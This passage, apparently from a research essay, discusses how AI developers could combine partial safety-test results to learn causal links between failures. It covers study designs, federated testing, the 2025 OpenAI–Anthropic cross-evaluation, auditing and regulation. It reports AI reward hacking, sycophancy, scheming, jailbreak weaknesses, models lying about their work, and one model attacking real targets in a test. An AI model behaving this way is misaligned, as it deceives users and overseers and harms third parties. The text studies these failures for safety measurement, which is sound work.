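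The alterations can also be artificial. A model that Redwood trained specifically to reward hack probably does so far more than a model that picked up the habit by accident. Suppose A's experiment moves reward hacking from almost never to almost always, and sycophancy rises by 30 points. Reducing reward hacking from 5% to 2% in an ordinary model might change sycophancy by much less than one point, or not at all if only heavy reward hackers become sycophantic. Such an experiment is better evidence that an arrow exists than of how much a developer would gain by acting on it. Before relying on the size of an effect measured at A, B would also need to know how the two companies' training differs.

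Even a developer with full access to its own records can be left with only a hypothesis about why its models behave differently. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets in UK AISI's test, Anthropic suggested that its newer models behaved better because of updated environments for reinforcement learning and alignment training, and offered some evidence. But those models differ from Mythos 5 in other ways too. To isolate the effect of the environments, Anthropic could retrain one of the newer models with the old environments and keep everything else the same. The same comparison would be cheap with a small model, but a small model might never attempt such an attack with either set of environments. Using a model as capable as Mythos 5 would avoid that problem but be very expensive.

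## What would developers have to share?

Handing over about ten altered models would settle the order of reward hacking (R) and sycophancy (Y), but A and B may prefer to share something less sensitive. They could run another test in common, let some ordinary models take both private tests, or disclose the unrecorded training factor (U) to someone they both trust. In the running example, without assuming linear effects, these options would add very different amounts to the two original tables:

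| What A and B share | What they learn about R and Y | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Models with altered reward hacking | whether reward hacking causes sycophancy | about 10, specially trained |
| Ordinary models that take both private tests | whether the two are related, and in which order | about 10 for the relation, 30 for the order |
| One more shared test | the order, if the new test happens to lie between them | depends on the new test |
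| U, disclosed to a trusted party | nothing, because U affects neither | no extra models |

Testing ordinary models for both failures is a good second choice. About ten would probably reveal the relation between R and Y, or expose the system of cancelling effects if that were the truth. Finding the order takes more models. If sycophancy came first, R would screen off Y from harmful compliance (F), but in the true chain it doesn't:

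```
Y and F with R held fixed:
  (0.70 − 0.80 × 0.56) / √((1 − 0.64)(1 − 0.3136)) = 0.51
  n = (2.80 / 0.559)² + 4 ≈ 29
```

Noise in the reward hacking test could leave a similar relation even if sycophancy came first, so A and B should also check that R and F are independent given Y.

Another shared test settles the order of R and Y only if it measures something that falls between them in the causal chain. Suppose both companies start to measure whether models lie about their own work (W), and the true chain is S → R → W → Y → F, where S is the amount of reinforcement learning. A's table then gives S → R → W → F and B's gives S → W → Y → F, so R comes before W and W before Y. A and B can't know in advance where a new test will fall. With larger suites, though, any extra overlap is likely to rule out some of the possible causal graphs, as it did in Nair and colleagues' simulations.

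U comes last only because it has no effect in the basic example. In the version where U raised both reward hacking and harmful compliance, reinforcement learning seemed to reduce harmful compliance directly, when it did not. Holding both R and U fixed would remove this false effect, but running more tests on the same models would not.

### Dividing the tests among the models

In a planned-missing design, each model takes only some of the tests, but the organisers choose the combinations so that, for any two tests, some models take both. Large school surveys use this design so that no pupil has to answer every question.

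Take four blocks of tests, which form six pairs, and 60 models, half from each company. Suppose that at present A skips sycophancy and B skips reward hacking. Instead, each model could skip one block in rotation, with 15 models in each group:

| | Harmful compliance | Reward hacking | Sycophancy | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Group 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
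| Group 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Group 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Reward hacking and sycophancy now meet in groups 1 and 4, which contain 30 models. The rotation requires no more testing than the present arrangement:

| Design | Blocks run in total | Pairs covered | Fewest models for any pair | Fewest models for any three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skips sycophancy, B skips reward hacking | 180 | 5 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
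| Each model skips one block in rotation | 180 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 15 |
| Each model takes two blocks in rotation | 120 | 6 of 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Every model takes everything | 240 | 6 of 6 | 60 | 60 |

The last column matters because checking whether one failure accounts for the correlation between two others requires all three results for the same models. The least demanding design covers every pair of failures but doesn't allow this check. The three-block rotation provides all three results for only 15 models, so an estimated remaining correlation of zero would have a 95% interval from −0.53 to 0.53.

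If n models each take m of k blocks, with even coverage, the number of models for each pair is

```
n × m(m − 1) / (k(k − 1))

 4 blocks, 3 per model:   60 × 6 / 12    = 30
20 blocks, 5 per model:   60 × 20 / 380  ≈ 3
```

So A and B couldn't rotate their whole suites. They would have to pick the few blocks they most want to relate to each other.

Developers should also assign models to groups at random within each company, before anyone sees a result. If company A's models filled groups 1 and 2 and company B's filled groups 3 and 4, differences between the groups could come from differences in how the two companies train their models. If a company chose which block to skip after a trial run, it would probably skip one where its models did badly.

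### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public interface, and both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

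OpenAI's tests covered four areas. The Claude models were generally good at following higher-priority instructions when a user tried to override them, and slightly better than o3 on one such test. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, they refused to answer as many as 70%, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model except o3. Anthropic also had concerns about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

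This is the second option in the ranking, because the same models took tests from both companies' private suites. But six models are far too few to learn a causal graph. The chance of detecting a correlation of 0.80 would be only 48%, and the chance of detecting the correlation of 0.28 between S and F would be 7%. If one variable perfectly screened off two others from each other, the 95% interval for their remaining correlation would run from −0.88 to 0.88. The six models also come from only two developers, and the exchange didn't cover training factors.

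Some of the scores were hard to compare as well. On one test of keeping a password secret, o3 and both Claude models scored 1.000, the maximum, so there was no difference between them to analyse. For another test, OpenAI's testers found prompts by attacking particular models and then reused them on the others, so they may have missed weaknesses specific to those other models. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for errors by the automatic grader. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons and suggested that more standardised testing software would make future exchanges easier.

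### Later agreements and government testing

No later exchange of this kind appears to have produced public results. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on another attempt in 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that the two companies got as far as drafting contracts before abandoning the deal for unknown reasons.

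They do work together in other ways. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that an OpenAI executive said in September 2026 that the company had been collaborating on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. The three also plan a standards body and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common standards could make columns with the same name more comparable. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* already recommends that outside evaluators disclose which system they tested, what tools it had and how they tried to bring out its abilities.

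Government institutes are better placed to fill in the missing pairs, because they can run the same test on several companies' models. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the American and British institutes test their most advanced models before release (McCann 2026, *The New Standard*). UK AISI also describes a third joint testing exercise by an international network of institutes, after earlier ones in November 2024 and February 2025. Participants came from nine members, including Singapore, Japan and the European Commission. The exercise aimed to agree on good methods for testing AI agents rather than to build a large table of models.

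Researchers can run public tests without the developers' cooperation. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from nine developers on items from the same 19 safety benchmarks. Its results cover all 171 pairs of benchmarks, whereas the table of published results is mostly blank. However, 18 models are enough to reliably detect only strong relations between benchmarks, and the data don't include the private tests or the training factors.

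### Testing for independence without exchanging tables

Companies that won't show each other their rows can still analyse some of them together. Hahn and colleagues' fedCI-IOD, published in 2026, runs the independence tests of IOD across several parties while each keeps its own data. To test whether S and F are related, it compares two regressions, one that predicts F from S and one that leaves S out:

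1. A coordinating server sends both companies the same starting coefficients.
2. Each company uses its own rows to calculate a few sums, and sends only those.
3. The server adds the sums together, improves the coefficients and sends them back. This repeats until the coefficients settle.
4. Each company calculates how well the two final regressions fit its rows. The server adds up the results and checks whether including S improved the fit by more than chance would.

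In Hahn and colleagues' notation, the third step is

```
new coefficients = (Σ XᵀWX)⁻¹ × (Σ XᵀWz)
```

where X holds a company's predictors, z its adjusted outcomes and W a weight for each row, and Σ adds up the companies. Each entry is a sum over rows, so adding A's and B's sums gives the same total as one calculation on a combined table.

The four models from the earlier pooling example show this on a small scale. With a straight line and a separate average for each company, the sums are:

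| | Σ (S − average S)² | Σ (S − average S)(F − average F) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −10 |
| B | 50 | −10 |
| Total | 100 | −20 |

The slope is −20/100 = −0.20, the same as within each company, and neither company has revealed a row.

To hide their individual sums from the server, the companies add masks that cancel out when added together. If A and B each have a sum of 50, and A adds 731 while B subtracts 731, the server receives 781 and −681, which still total 100.

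The joint test succeeded in Hahn and colleagues' example where IOD had found no consistent graph. Two parties tested the same relation and got p-values of 0.092 and 0.325. Fisher's method turned these into 0.135, so IOD treated the variables as independent. The joint test gave 0.034, and fedCI-IOD recovered the correct graph. The test statistics help to explain the difference:

```
Fisher's method:   4.776 + 2.246 = 7.022, four degrees of freedom   →  p = 0.135
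Joint test:        6.775, two degrees of freedom                    →  p = 0.034
```

The joint statistic is slightly smaller, but Fisher's method has twice the degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of separate effects that chance could produce) because it allows the relation to differ between the parties. The joint test assumes that the relation is the same for both and allows only their average levels to differ. If reinforcement learning raised harmful compliance at A and lowered it equally at B, the joint test could miss both effects, while Fisher's method might detect them.

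The joint test's advantage over Fisher's method also depends on the number of parties. In simulations with 1,000 rows, Hahn and colleagues measured the error in the final graphs on a scale from 0 to 1. With 12 parties, the average error was 0.286 for the joint test and 0.344 for Fisher's method. With four parties, it was 0.287 and 0.306. A handful of AI developers would therefore gain less from the joint test than a large group of hospitals would.

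Some information still leaks. Hahn and colleagues note that repeated updates can let someone reconstruct data, especially from small datasets, and AI developers' datasets are very small. Masks don't help much with two companies, because anyone who knows A's sums can subtract them from the total to find B's. Only A measures reward hacking, so the total for any test that includes reward hacking consists entirely of A's figures. Differences between the companies' average levels can also be sensitive, although one version of the method keeps these private.

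The method cannot estimate the relation between R and Y. Neither company has both columns, so both would send masked zeros and the server would have nothing to fit.

### Disclosure to auditors and governments

An auditor could look at U without making it public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors secure access to confidential information, including how companies train their models. The most sensitive details might go only to some members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An auditor who worked with both A and B could then check whether an unrecorded factor explained a relation between two failures, and publish the answer without revealing the companies' training recipes.

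Outside evaluators have asked for much of what developers would have to share. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's interviews, reports that evaluators want checkpoints from throughout training, the environments that reward models during reinforcement learning, and evaluation logs. As of September, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised deeper access but had not said what it would include.

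*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for the audits to finish. If each company hires a different auditor and the auditors may not share what they find, the same pairs of variables will remain in separate datasets. Limits on publication could be another obstacle. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, which relays a Reuters investigation, reports that both companies cited confidentiality when they tried to control what independent evaluators could publish.

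The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes some of this information, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation covers the number of parameters, the computing power used for training, the main design choices and how the developer obtained and selected its data. The public gets much less, mainly a summary of training content such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra.

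The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and assess serious risks. Emmerson and colleagues point out that it does not specify which technical tests to use, so A and B could both comply with test suites that don't overlap. The AI Office could still be a useful trusted party, because it can request both companies' files. But the documentation need not include the exact share of each data source, and the Office has to protect trade secrets.

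American state laws focus more on safety procedures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, with a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A separate California law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on safety plans and incident reports. None of these laws would require anyone to combine A's reward hacking scores with B's sycophancy scores.

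### Why companies might refuse

A company that tests a competitor's model learns where the model fails. Ehsan, writing for investors, argues that this disadvantages the tested company immediately, while the safety benefit is spread across everyone. The tester could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. And if a company released a model after a competitor had warned it in writing about a failure, the warning could count against that company in court. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing is unlikely to last unless a rule requires every company to take part.

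The liability problem is real, but the other two seem manageable for this purpose. A causal analysis needs one score per model and test, not the transcripts that show how to cause each failure. In 2025, OpenAI tested the Claude models through a public interface, which paying customers could already use to imitate them. Brundage and colleagues add that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

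Altered models need more protection, because A would have trained them to misbehave. A could keep these models on its own computers, let B send them a fixed number of prompts, and then delete the models.

Sharing a test can also ruin it, because A might train on B's sycophancy questions, deliberately or by accident. For a similar reason, Emmerson and colleagues base their final scores on rewritten benchmark questions instead of the originals. But rewriting can change what a test measures. In a blind check, only 83% of a sample of rewritten items still tested the same harm. Instead of sharing its questions, B could run the test on A's models itself, if A agreed not to store the prompts. An auditor could do the same for both companies.

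Cost is a weaker objection to testing existing models than to training new ones. Asking 30 existing models 200 sycophancy questions each would produce 6,000 answers, which is little work for a company that serves millions of users. Tests of agents on long tasks cost more, and companies may no longer keep old models ready to run. Training ten altered models near the frontier would be far more expensive, so A and B would probably start with small ones.

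### A trial on open models

Before asking companies to share anything, researchers could check whether fusion works on models that anyone can download. The trial would start from a complete table and hide parts of it:

1. Collect open models with documented training, run all of them on the same safety tests, and learn a causal graph from the full table.
2. Divide the models between two imaginary developers. Hide one test result from each, and hide a training factor from both.
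3. Give the two incomplete tables to IOD, to the methods that assume linear effects, and to statistical matching for comparison.
4. Check whether the full-data graph is consistent with the output, how many other graphs remain, and how well each method predicts the hidden correlation.
5. Repeat with other pairs of hidden tests.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues already have part of the table. Their results for 134 models on eight safety benchmarks give 28 pairs of benchmarks to hide in turn. The researchers would have to add training factors, which are available for only some open models. The split could follow Hahn and colleagues' simulations, which have three shared variables and two that never appear together.

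The researchers should split the models by developer as well as at random, because a random split makes the two halves alike and the task easier than the real problem. In a split by developer, one imaginary company might get all the Llama models and the other all the Qwen models. With 67 models on each side, a test has 80% power to detect correlations of about 0.34 or more. Repeating the trial with 20 on each side, which is closer to what real companies might face, would raise that minimum to 0.59.

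Comparing the versions would help locate the problem. If fusion worked when the researchers split the models randomly but not when they split them by developer, differences in training would be the likely cause. If it worked with 67 models on each side but not with 20, the main obstacle would be having too few models. If it failed even on large random halves, the methods' assumptions probably don't suit safety tests.

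Recovering the full-data graph would not prove that it is right. The researchers could also train a set of small models themselves, randomly assigning the amount of reinforcement learning and the share of one data source. They would then know which failures each factor affects and could check the fused graphs against those effects.
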